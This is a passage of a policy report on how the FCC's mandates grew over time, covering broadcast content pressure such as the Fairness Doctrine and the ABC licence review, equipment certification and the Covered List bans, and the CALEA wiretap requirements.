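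The Fairness Doctrine took the FCC further into regulating content. In 1949 the agency dropped its ban on editorials by station owners and, in exchange, required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. It derived both duties from the public-interest phrase. Congress mentioned them approvingly in a 1959 amendment but did not clearly enact them.

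The constitutional test of the fairness doctrine began with WGCB, a small Pennsylvania station that in 1964 aired an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to give it to him. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC without dissent. It reasoned that because many more people wanted frequencies than could have them, the government could require a licensee to share its channel, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of the broadcaster. The station argued that the doctrine would make broadcasters avoid controversy. The Court called that danger speculative but said it could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

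Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that Democratic operatives had organised complaints under the fairness doctrine in the 1960s to make airtime expensive for right-wing broadcasters. In 1972 the appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's refusal to renew the licence of WXUR, a conservative religious station, in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FCC had cited violations of the doctrine and false statements about the station's planned programmes.

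The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. A year later the appeals court held that the 1959 amendment had not made the doctrine law, which left the agency free to drop it. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write it into statute, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abandoned the doctrine that August. Two related rules, on personal attacks and political editorials, lasted until 2000. The FCC had given up a power that Congress wanted it to keep, which agencies rarely do. But the public-interest phrase remained in the statute, so a later commission could try to use it as the basis for a similar rule.

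The scarcity argument is much weaker now that cable and the internet carry more channels than anyone can watch. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026) that the Supreme Court should overrule the line of cases that began with *NBC*. The Court has not done so, and the FCC may therefore still impose duties on a television station that no government could impose on a newspaper.

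### Pressure without an order

Broadcasters call the FCC's informal influence "regulation by raised eyebrow". Since 1960 the law has expressly let the agency renew a licence for less than the usual term. A station renewed for one year formally loses nothing, but it must soon apply again, so it has good reason to be careful. The agency can also issue a notice to all broadcasters. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1973) reprints a 1971 notice reminding stations of their responsibility for song lyrics about drugs, along with a commissioner's dissent.

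The best-documented episode concerned sex and violence on television. In 1974 congressional committees pressed the FCC to act, and its chairman, Richard Wiley, held meetings with the heads of the three networks. By 1975 the networks and the broadcasters' trade association had adopted a "family viewing" policy, which kept programmes unsuitable for children out of the early evening. The FCC had issued no rule. The Writers Guild and several producers sued, and in *Writers Guild of America v. FCC* (1976) Judge Warren Ferguson held that Wiley had violated the First Amendment by using the threat of regulation to obtain the policy.

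An appeals court set the judgment aside in 1979, ruling that the FCC should have considered the complaint first. The writers had convinced a judge that officials had pressured the networks, but four years after the policy began they had no remedy.

The Supreme Court restated the law on such pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

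The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce a third party into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a person could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

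The rule covers demands that a regulator makes privately alongside a licence, even if it never writes them down. Victims may still be unable to recover damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### Conditions on mergers

Anyone who buys a station needs the FCC's consent to transfer its licence, and the standard is again the public interest. The FCC can stop a deal without rejecting it. In February 2023, under a Democratic chairwoman, its staff sent the investment firm Standard General's purchase of the TEGNA stations to a hearing, and the deal collapsed in May when its financing expired. Companies therefore offer commitments to win approval, and the FCC records them as voluntary.

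Skydance Media's $8 billion merger with Paramount, the owner of CBS, needed the FCC's consent in 2025. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had revived a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris, and President Trump was suing CBS over the same interview. Paramount settled the lawsuit for $16 million in early July. Skydance promised to reflect a range of viewpoints in its news, appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias, and have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one.

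The promise about news is a leverage condition under the criteria for mission creep, because Congress had not authorised the FCC to supervise a network's editorial balance and Skydance could hardly refuse. Carr could reply that the public-interest standard has always covered the quality of service, which is arguable after *KFKB* and *Red Lion*. The DEI promise is closer to the agency's rules, which forbid discrimination in hiring, but the FCC obtained it without finding a violation. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* reports that Verizon, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T made similar promises to get their own deals approved. A government that wants to influence the output of AI models could ask for similar commitments, and a 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing already refers to ideological neutrality.

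### The dispute over ABC

On his late-night ABC comedy show in September 2025, Jimmy Kimmel talked about the reaction to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later FCC chairman Brendan Carr told a podcaster that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". According to a transcript published by FIRE, a free-speech group, he added that local stations risked "fines or license revocations" if they kept running Kimmel. The FCC's policy against news distortion covers the deliberate falsification of news about a significant event, and the agency usually wants evidence from outside the broadcast. Applying the policy to a comedian's monologue would greatly broaden it.

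Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval to buy TEGNA, dropped the show within hours. ABC then suspended it, and brought it back within a week. Nearly every factor in *Vullo* was present. The speaker controlled the licences, named the consequences and got what he wanted the same day. No court has ruled on that episode by itself, probably because Nexstar did not want to sue.

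The second round went further. On 27 April 2026 Trump called on ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about the President and the first lady. The next day the FCC's Media Bureau gave all eight ABC-owned stations a month to apply for renewals that were not due before 2028. Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) describes the two-page order. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), the agency had not used its early-review power for more than half a century and had never reviewed all of a network's own stations at once. The stations filed "under protest" on 28 May. A day later the FCC reminded all broadcasters of their public-interest obligations, much as it had done over drug lyrics.

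The FCC's stated reason for the early licence review is that Disney, ABC's parent company, may have discriminated in employment through its DEI programmes. *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that Carr also blamed Disney's evasive answers to requests for documents. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) describes an interview in which he argued more broadly that broadcasters get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and owe the public something in return. He has also tried to bring ABC's talk show *The View* under the equal-time rules for candidates, although the FCC classed it as an exempt news programme in 2002.

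Free Press, a media advocacy group, told the FCC that other broadcasters had settled discrimination cases without any threat to their licences. Less than a year earlier, Sinclair, a large station owner, had agreed to pay $100,000 in one such case. TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) that the employment rule does not clearly forbid what Disney did, and that the FCC should bring an ordinary enforcement action if it has evidence of a violation. It also calls the public-interest standard "hopelessly vague". These are strong objections to the timing and the choice of remedy, but they do not show that Disney's employment practices were lawful, and the FCC could still investigate those practices.

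ABC sued in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review, writing, "This is not a close case" (Associated Press, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, 2026). She found that ABC would probably show that the FCC had retaliated against protected speech, and that the possible loss of its licences was enough to silence "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". The FCC said the ruling was wrong on the facts and the law, and that it expected to win in the end. Five days later, Butts reported in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (2026) that Carr had not changed his position.

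### How far the limits held

Section 326 has been a weak limit for most of its history. The *KFKB* court confined it to censorship before broadcast, which the FCC seldom needs. ABC won its injunction under the First Amendment, which would protect it even without Section 326. A ban on censorship could be a stronger limit if it also barred the agency from considering lawful speech when deciding whether to renew a licence or approve a transfer.

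Congress narrowed the renewal standard in 1996 and allowed licence terms of up to eight years. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations, and has no pattern of lesser violations that amounts to abuse. It may not compare the station with a rival applicant, and it cannot refuse renewal without a hearing. These changes made renewal close to automatic for most stations. But the public interest condition still uses the wording from 1927, and the FCC could bypass the longer terms by demanding an early renewal application.

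The 1927 Act barred the commission from renewing a licence more than thirty days before it expired, and the Communications Act has kept that rule. The FCC can therefore open a review years in advance, but it cannot end the uncertainty by granting the renewal until the last thirty days. The stations may stay on the air in the meantime. CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* reports that at the October hearing ABC's lawyer compared the uncertainty to waiting with the network's "head on a guillotine".

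Going to court took ABC about seven months from the date of the order, including more than three months after it sued. The FCC also argued that the court could not hear the case because Congress lets only the appeals courts review FCC orders (Shridhar, 2026, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*). If a broadcaster had to wait for a final order, a review that never finished would be almost impossible to challenge.

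A company that objects to a decision by FCC staff generally has to ask the full commission to review it before going to an appeals court, and the commission can leave the request unanswered. Opponents of Nexstar's purchase of TEGNA faced this problem after the FCC approved the deal in March 2026. In *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026), Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, complained that the companies had received clearance and approval and closed the deal on the same day. The opponents, including the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, petitioned the D.C. Circuit (2026), the appeals court in Washington, to make the FCC rule on their request. Meanwhile, a federal court in California had ordered Nexstar to run the TEGNA stations, which it already owned, separately.

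*Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes Gomez calling the FCC "a paper tiger whose threats crumble" when broadcasters defend their rights. That is true of a company in ABC's position, with licences that run until at least 2028 and no urgent request before the agency. Paramount, by contrast, needed FCC approval to close an $8 billion deal, and Nexstar needed it to buy TEGNA. AliKhan also declined to bar the FCC from informal threats in general, because ABC had not specified what future threats might be, so a broadcaster that receives one will have to bring a new case.

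## Testing of telephone and radio equipment

The FCC requires testing of telephone and radio equipment. Its telephone rules have guarded against the same four harms since the 1970s. Its radio rules are based on a 1968 law about interference, but the agency now uses them to keep most new foreign-made drones and home routers off the American market.

### AT&T's ban on outside devices

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T owned most of the American telephone system and decided what customers could attach to it. Its tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, banned every device AT&T had not supplied, even one that made no electrical contact with the line.

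The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. The FCC upheld AT&T's ban on it, partly because the cup slightly muffled the speaker's voice. In *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. The judges said that a customer could get the same effect by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, and that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

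AT&T kept a general ban in the tariff it filed in 1957 and applied it to the Carterfone, a cradle that relayed a telephone conversation to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter's company in Texas made about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, according to the FCC. Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court referred the question to the FCC. In June 1968 the FCC ruled unanimously that the ban had been unlawful from the start. The FCC also invited telephone companies to file new tariffs that would protect the network from harm, according to the online History of Computer Communications.

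AT&T's new tariffs let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged for. The tariffs also reserved dialling and other signalling for AT&T's own units. Competitors objected that AT&T was again assuming harm without showing any. The FCC let the tariffs take effect anyway. *In the Matter of American Telephone and Telegraph Co* (1968) includes a dissent by Commissioner Nicholas Johnson.

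The FCC then considered replacing AT&T's protective devices with a registration programme, under which customers could plug any device that passed a set of tests straight into the network. State regulators resisted, partly because they feared that AT&T would raise local rates if it lost its income from renting out equipment. In 1973 their national association and 17 states published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment, which found that the equipment had harmed service quality. The study was weak evidence because its data came from AT&T, which wanted to reverse *Carterfone*. The FCC adopted the registration programme in 1975, and a federal appeals court upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. FCC* (1977).

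### The four harms

The programme's rules, Part 68 of the FCC's regulations, define harm with a closed list. GPO (2012), the federal government's printer, gives the wording in full, and the current text has barely changed. The four harms are:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to the company's equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the people on the user's calls

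Engineers can use measurements to test for each of these harms. A laboratory drops the device, hits it with voltage surges and checks that it still cannot put a dangerous voltage on the line. It measures the strength of the outgoing signal, because a strong signal can leak into neighbouring lines. It also checks that the device does not disrupt the equipment that records when a call begins.

The exception in the fourth harm kept the FCC from judging quality. If a cheap telephone makes its owner sound terrible, only the owner and the people on the owner's calls suffer, and the rules leave the problem to them. The *Hush-A-Phone* court drew the same distinction between private and public effects. The list of harms doesn't mention price or usefulness, so a manufacturer never had to show that anyone needed its product.

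The rules also limit what a telephone company may do about a device that causes trouble. It may temporarily cut off service if that is reasonable. But according to FindLaw's *Incidence of harm*, it must promptly notify the customer, allow time to fix the problem and explain how to complain to the FCC.

The list of four harms came from the FCC, not Congress. The FCC built the programme on its general power to stop telephone companies from imposing unreasonable terms, so it could probably have lengthened the list by an ordinary rulemaking. It may have chosen not to partly because the programme existed to enforce a right that customers had already won in court. A new test unrelated to the network would have looked a lot like the ban that the FCC had just struck down.

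### Handing the standards to a private council

In 1996 Congress told the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and drop those that competition had made unnecessary. One such review led the FCC to privatise most of the telephone programme in a November 2000 order, which took effect in 2001. Industry standards bodies now write the technical tests. A private council, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, publishes them and keeps the register of approved equipment. Two trade associations sponsor the council, and its members include telephone companies and equipment makers.

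The FCC kept control of the programme's purpose. The four harms remain in federal regulations, and the council's tests are legally binding only to the extent that they protect against those harms. Anyone who thinks a test goes beyond that can appeal to the FCC. The engineers can therefore update the tests as technology changes, but they can't add a fifth harm.

The same order let manufacturers approve their own products. Under a supplier's declaration of conformity, a company has its device tested, declares that it meets the standards, registers it and starts selling. Manufacturers can instead ask a private certification body for approval. The mandate, which began with government registration, thus became close to a notification requirement.

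Congress did make some additions. Laws passed in 1982 and 1988 required telephones to work with hearing aids, and the FCC used the 1988 law to require volume controls. After a 1991 law against unwanted calls and faxes, the FCC required fax machines to print the sender's identity on each page. None of these requirements protects the network, but Congress debated each addition and confined it to a particular feature, so these were extensions rather than mission creep.

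The telephone mandate may also have stayed narrow because it lost importance. It covers equipment that connects to wired telephone service, and most Americans have moved to mobile phones and the internet. A government that wants leverage over modern electronics would get far more from the radio rules than from Part 68.

### How radio certification works

Congress passed the radio law nine days after the *Carterfone* decision. Until then the FCC could act against someone who used a device that caused interference, but not against the company that made it. The 1968 law, section 302a of Title 47, let the FCC regulate the "interference potential" of devices before anyone sold them. It also required the agency to act in line with "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", the standard the FCC had used to judge broadcasters' programmes.

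The law covers far more than radios, because almost any digital circuit emits some radio energy. A product that transmits on purpose, such as a mobile phone or a Wi-Fi router, usually needs certification:

1. The manufacturer sends a sample to an accredited private laboratory.
2. The laboratory runs the sample in a shielded room or on a test range and measures its emissions against the FCC's limits.
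3. The manufacturer sends the results, with photographs and technical documents, to a private certification body that the FCC has recognised.
4. The certification body approves the device on the FCC's behalf, and the FCC has 30 days to set the approval aside.

Selling such a product without certification is unlawful, so certification is a licence, even though a private company issues it. A supplier's declaration is usually enough for products that emit radio energy only as a by-product, such as computer monitors.

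The scope of equipment authorisation had already grown slightly before it included security. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to refuse authorisation to scanners that could pick up mobile phone calls, to protect privacy. In 1996 it told the agency to finish its rules on human exposure to radio waves, and laboratories now measure how much energy a phone deposits in the body. The privacy rule had little to do with interference, but Congress had ordered both additions.

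### From subsidy rule to equipment ban

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, required the FCC to publish a list of communications equipment that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. At first, being on this Covered List meant only that carriers could not use federal subsidies to buy the equipment. Congress also set up a fund, initially $1.9 billion, to help carriers replace the equipment. The first list, in March 2021, covered five Chinese companies that Congress had already named in a defence law: Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera.

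In June 2021 the FCC proposed to refuse authorisation to new equipment on the list. It argued that its existing powers, including those under the 1968 law, already allowed this. That was a bold reading, since the equipment caused no interference, but the courts never had to decide whether those powers were enough on their own. In November 2021 Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which ordered the FCC to adopt such a ban within a year. The FCC adopted it in November 2022 by four votes to none.

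*The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (Wallsten, 2026), by the president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that public comment made the FCC's 2022 ban more precise. The FCC barred all new telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For the other three companies, it froze applications until the companies documented safeguards against sales for sensitive uses. After companies objected to the original proposal, the FCC also decided that the ban would cover handsets with broadband speeds of at least 200 kilobits per second but not basic radios.

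Hikvision and Dahua sued, and in 2024 the appeals court in Washington upheld the ban, largely because Congress had known what was on the list when it passed the 2021 Act. But the court found the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad and sent it back to the agency, so that a ban on cameras for sensitive sites would not extend to nearly every other use.

Under these rules, laboratories still measure radio emissions but do not test products for security. The applicant certifies on a form that the product is not on the Covered List, and other parts of the government make the security judgement.

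### Products already on sale

The Secure Equipment Act barred the FCC from revoking existing authorisations through the rules that the Act required. But it allowed the agency to consider revocation in a separate rulemaking, and in October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for stopping the import and sale of models it had already approved. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the list, reports that the FCC used the procedure in June 2026 against equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. Owners may keep using the equipment.

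Hikvision has challenged this power too. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reports that the judges did not seem persuaded at the hearing in October 2026. If the company loses, an FCC certificate will protect manufacturers much less than they once assumed.

### Who may own a test laboratory

The FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about three quarters of the electronics sold in the United States. In May 2025 the agency voted to withdraw recognition from any laboratory or certification body in which a "prohibited entity" holds 10% or more. Prohibited entities include companies on the Covered List or certain other government security lists, and the governments of designated foreign adversaries such as China and Russia. Laboratories must also disclose every owner with a stake of 5% or more.

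This rule has a fairly strong legal basis. In 1996 Congress let the FCC rely on private testers and set whatever qualifications for them it thought appropriate. The rule also protects the integrity of testing, because a laboratory that answers to a hostile government might hide a dangerous transmitter as easily as an excessive signal. The FCC then asked whether to exclude every laboratory in an adversary country, whoever owned it. That would be harder to defend as a way to protect that integrity, although a government can pressure private companies within its borders.

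### Bans by country of origin

Until December 2025 the Covered List named companies. Congress had given security agencies a year to review products from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, and required the FCC to list the companies by 23 December 2025 unless an agency cleared them, as Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* explains. On 21 December a committee convened by the White House went further, finding that all foreign-made drones and their critical components posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC listed them the next day.

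Consumer routers followed in March 2026, and in July the FCC added advanced mobile robots and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Models that already had authorisation could stay on sale, but new foreign-made models needed an exemption to get it. The router ban applies to manufacturers of any nationality. "Production" includes design and assembly, so the ban covers a router that an American company designs in California and assembles in Vietnam.

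In its router notice, the FCC (2026) concluded that it was "required" to list whatever the committee identified. The 2019 Act does oblige it to act on findings by certain bodies, including interagency committees with security expertise. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), earlier listings relied on established reviewers such as the Commerce Department and the committee that vets foreign telecoms companies. A committee that the White House assembles for the purpose gives the President a much more direct route to a ban.

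Congress clearly authorised the listing of DJI and Autel. The FCC's authority for the wider bans is much less clear. The Act requires the FCC to list equipment "produced or provided by any entity" if that entity's equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC says in its notice that it identified the routers "by place of production, not by entity". A court that reads the statute for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, could decide that Congress authorised bans on suppliers but not on countries. The government would probably reply that a finding about every foreign producer covers each of them, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess security findings.

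Getting a court to answer the question is difficult. FCC staff, not the commissioners, announced the listings, and Goel and colleagues explain that the agency has argued in court that companies must go to the full commission first. Opponents of the Nexstar merger met the same obstacle. DJI sued in February 2026.

### The price of an exemption

A manufacturer can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval", which lasts up to 18 months. For routers, the application must name the company's owners, list all the router's parts and give the origin of its software. This information is relevant to security, but the applicant must also explain why it does not make the router in the United States, submit a plan with dates for making it there, describe its planned investment over the next one to five years, and report progress every quarter. The guidance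 sets no deadline for a decision and offers no appeal.

The manufacturing plan looks like a leverage condition, because a promise to build a factory in Ohio does not show whether a router from Taiwan has a back door. The committee, however, treats dependence on foreign factories as a danger in itself. Its finding lists supply disruption as a risk alongside hacking, and its drone finding quotes a national strategy that calls industrial strength the "highest priority of national economic policy". When the government defines the harm that broadly, the stated purpose covers a demand for domestic investment and would cover almost any other industrial policy.

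The government's later changes to the inverter ban support this interpretation. In August 2026 the Department of War exempted inverters that qualify for a particular manufacturing tax credit, although eligibility for the credit does not affect whether hackers can reach an inverter. The department reasoned that Congress meant the credit for domestic production, so these inverters were not really foreign and, according to the FCC (2026), did not pose the risks identified a month earlier.

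Other exemptions had more to do with risk. By June the FCC had exempted toy drones and, until January 2027, drones that the Pentagon had already vetted. But it also exempted drone components that met a "Buy American" standard, which generally requires domestic parts to make up more than 65% of the cost, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

### The security case and the trade objection

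One argument for using radio certification this way is that Chinese state-sponsored groups have broken into American networks through home and office routers. Nearly every electronic product already needs the FCC's authorisation, so the government can stop a dangerous one before it reaches millions of homes, without building a new agency. Goel and colleagues note that the FCC usually updates its Covered List on the next business day after a finding. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, wants the FCC to go further, because thousands of authorised devices still contain components from listed companies. Both parties backed the two underlying laws. *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr defended the process on 30 September 2026 as "working exceptionally well".

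Wallsten accepts that the threat is real but doubts that country of manufacture is a good guide to it. One of the main hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon, mostly exploited routers from Cisco and Netgear, two American companies that had stopped issuing security updates for old models. A ban on new foreign models does not fix those old routers. It also treats a router from Finland like one from China, and it exempts routers for the federal government's own use, which is odd if they are too dangerous for home use. Wallsten calls the onshoring requirement "industrial policy masquerading as a national security framework".

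He concedes that a hostile state could tamper with hardware in the factory, so some attention to origin is sensible. He proposes banning manufacturers with documented links to hostile intelligence services and requiring every manufacturer to secure its supply chain and maintain its software. This fits the evidence better than a worldwide ban, but it would be slower because officials would have to investigate companies one by one.

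The bans are also expensive. Project DISCO, a blog of the technology trade association CCIA, estimates their supply-chain cost at about $4.4 billion over five years. CCIA's members include companies that buy and sell this equipment, so the figure deserves some caution, but the cost is bound to be large because American factories make almost no home routers.

The radio mandate is still growing. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused to authorise products containing certain chips from listed companies, wherever the final product comes from. *Covered List Roundup*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the agency blocked two products within about a week, and that manufacturers have no central list of suppliers to avoid. The FCC has also proposed to require certification for every drone, router, inverter and advanced robot, including those made in the United States, and has asked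 whether authorisations should expire. If it adopts both ideas, an American drone maker that can now use a supplier's declaration would need a certificate to sell a new model, and would have to renew it to keep selling that model.

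## The wiretap mandate for telephone companies

The FCC also administers the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994 to help the police. It requires telephone companies to build networks that the government can tap when a court allows it. Congress wrote an unusually long list of scope limits into the Act and has not amended it since 1996.

CALEA regulates how networks are designed but does not require testing before they open. A company may launch a new service before anyone has written a standard for tapping it. If police cannot carry out a wiretap, a court can order the company to fix the network and fine it up to $10,000 a day. But a design mandate can grow in much the same ways as a testing mandate. Officials can apply it to new products, demand more features or use it for another purpose, and they have tried all three with CALEA.

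### What a network must be able to do

Police could once tap a telephone by finding the copper wire that ran to the house. Mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made this harder, and the FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technology had kept agencies from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. CALEA therefore requires a carrier to be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept those and no others
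- isolate "call-identifying information", such as the numbers a customer dials
- deliver both to the government somewhere other than the carrier's premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the government has no authority to intercept

The Act gave police no new authority to intercept calls. To listen to a call, they still need a wiretap warrant, which requires probable cause. To collect only phone numbers, they need a "pen register" order, which is much easier to get because an officer only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. TR45's *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), a guide from a telecoms standards committee, quotes Congress's aim of preserving a "narrowly focused capability" for the police without sacrificing privacy or holding back new technology.

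### The limits in the text

The first limit is that the Act gives no law enforcement agency or officer the power to require a specific design or to prohibit a company from adopting any equipment, service or feature. The FBI therefore can't block a new telephone service for being hard to tap. But this clause restrains only law enforcement, and a separate clause lets the FCC set technical standards in some circumstances.

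The Act also exempts "information services", which store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". The Act's definition of these services expressly includes electronic messaging and electronic publishing. It exempts private networks too.

Under the encryption clause, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Congress wrote the clause a year after the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys.

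Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows them counts as complying with the Act. The FCC may set a standard itself only if someone petitions it because an industry standard is missing or deficient. The FCC's standard must be cost-effective, protect privacy, keep costs down for residential customers, encourage new technology and give carriers reasonable time to comply.

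Congress also authorised $500 million to help carriers upgrade. If a carrier asked for money to modify equipment installed by January 1995 and the government did not agree to pay, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. For newer equipment, a carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not reasonably achievable. If the FCC agrees, the attorney general must either pay the extra cost or accept the network as it is. As with deemed clearance, the company benefits when the government does nothing.

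### The FBI's punch list

The industry negotiated with the FBI for two years before publishing a standard that satisfied neither the FBI nor privacy groups. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the FCC to remove two capabilities. One reported which antenna tower a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call, and the other covered data that travels in packets, as internet traffic does. The Justice Department and the FBI asked for nine more capabilities, which became known as the punch list.

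In 1999 the FCC kept both disputed capabilities, added four of the nine in full and two in part, and rejected the other three. The four additions would have shown police:

- every digit a caller dialled after a call connected
- when someone joined a conference call, left it or went on hold
- when a customer used features such as call forwarding
- signals from the network to the phone, such as busy tones and message alerts

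Collecting the dialled digits was the most intrusive, because people also use the keypad to enter bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers. The government argued that police could receive all the digits with the weaker order, as long as they used reasonably available technology to avoid processing those that were content.

The appeals court in Washington struck down all four additions in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). Congress had defined call-identifying information as signals that identify a communication's "origin, direction, destination, or termination", and the industry had taken this to mean telephone numbers. The FCC had not explained why the definition covered a busy signal, or what was wrong with the industry's reading. Judge David Tatel wrote that letting the FCC skip this explanation would weaken "the major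 role Congress obviously expected industry to play".

The court also found that the FCC had neglected cost and privacy. The FCC estimated that the punch list would add $414 million to the $916 million cost of the industry standard. It had called each addition "not so exorbitant" without identifying what cost would be exorbitant. Its lawyer told the judges that the agency had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

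The judges upheld the requirements to report antenna towers and packet data, largely because the industry had put both in its own standard and the FCC had taken privacy seriously. The agency had refused a New York police request to track phones throughout a call by triangulating their signals, and the government conceded that police needed more than a pen register order to learn a phone's location.

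The court had ruled that the FCC's reasons were inadequate, not that the Act forbade the four capabilities, so the FCC was able to require all four again in 2002 by giving fuller reasons. A duty to give reasons can delay an agency and make it more careful, but it cannot do much to narrow a vague definition.

### From telephones to the internet

CALEA's "substantial replacement" clause lets the FCC treat a company that provides switching or transmission as a telephone carrier if its service replaces a "substantial portion" of local telephone service and covering it under the Act would serve the public interest. The FCC had never used this power when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it in March 2004 to extend the Act to broadband and internet telephony.

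In 2005 the FCC extended the mandate to broadband companies that run their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. FCC chairman Kevin Martin called the needs of law enforcement "of paramount importance" (*Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*, 2005). Critics argued that a service could not replace a substantial portion of the telephone system until many people used it. In *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), the FCC instead asked whether the service replaced a significant function for an individual customer. It reasoned that broadband did, because in 1994 people had reached the internet by dialling in over a telephone line.

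The exemption for information services was a bigger obstacle. In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable broadband was purely an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term almost as CALEA does, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 2005. Less than two months later, the FCC decided that broadband also had a separate telecommunications part under CALEA. Providers therefore had to make the transmission of an email tappable, but not its storage. The House committee report of 1994 supported both sides, because it listed internet service providers among the companies that CALEA did not cover but treated the transmission of an email as covered.

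The American Council on Education, which represents universities, challenged the order with other groups and lost two to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Writing for the majority, Judge David Sentelle pointed out that CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so CALEA could cover one part of a service and exempt another. The 1996 Act had no such wording and no replacement clause. CALEA also had a different purpose, law enforcement, and Congress had expressly left the FCC to decide which new services it should reach. Under *Chevron*, the court had to accept the FCC's reading if it was reasonable, even if another was better.

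Judge Harry Edwards replied that Congress had defined an information service as one that a company offers "via telecommunications", so if CALEA always covered the telecommunications part, the exemption for information services would be "an empty set". He called the FCC's reading "utter gobbledygook" and told the agency to ask Congress for a new law if it wanted more power. But he accepted that the clause could reach internet telephony, which does the same job as a telephone.

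Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, sided with Edwards. In CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, he complained that the ruling stretched a law about the telephones of 1994 to cover "the Internet of 2006". RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC* reports that FCC commissioner Deborah Tate had insisted the agency was "not expanding the reach of the statute".

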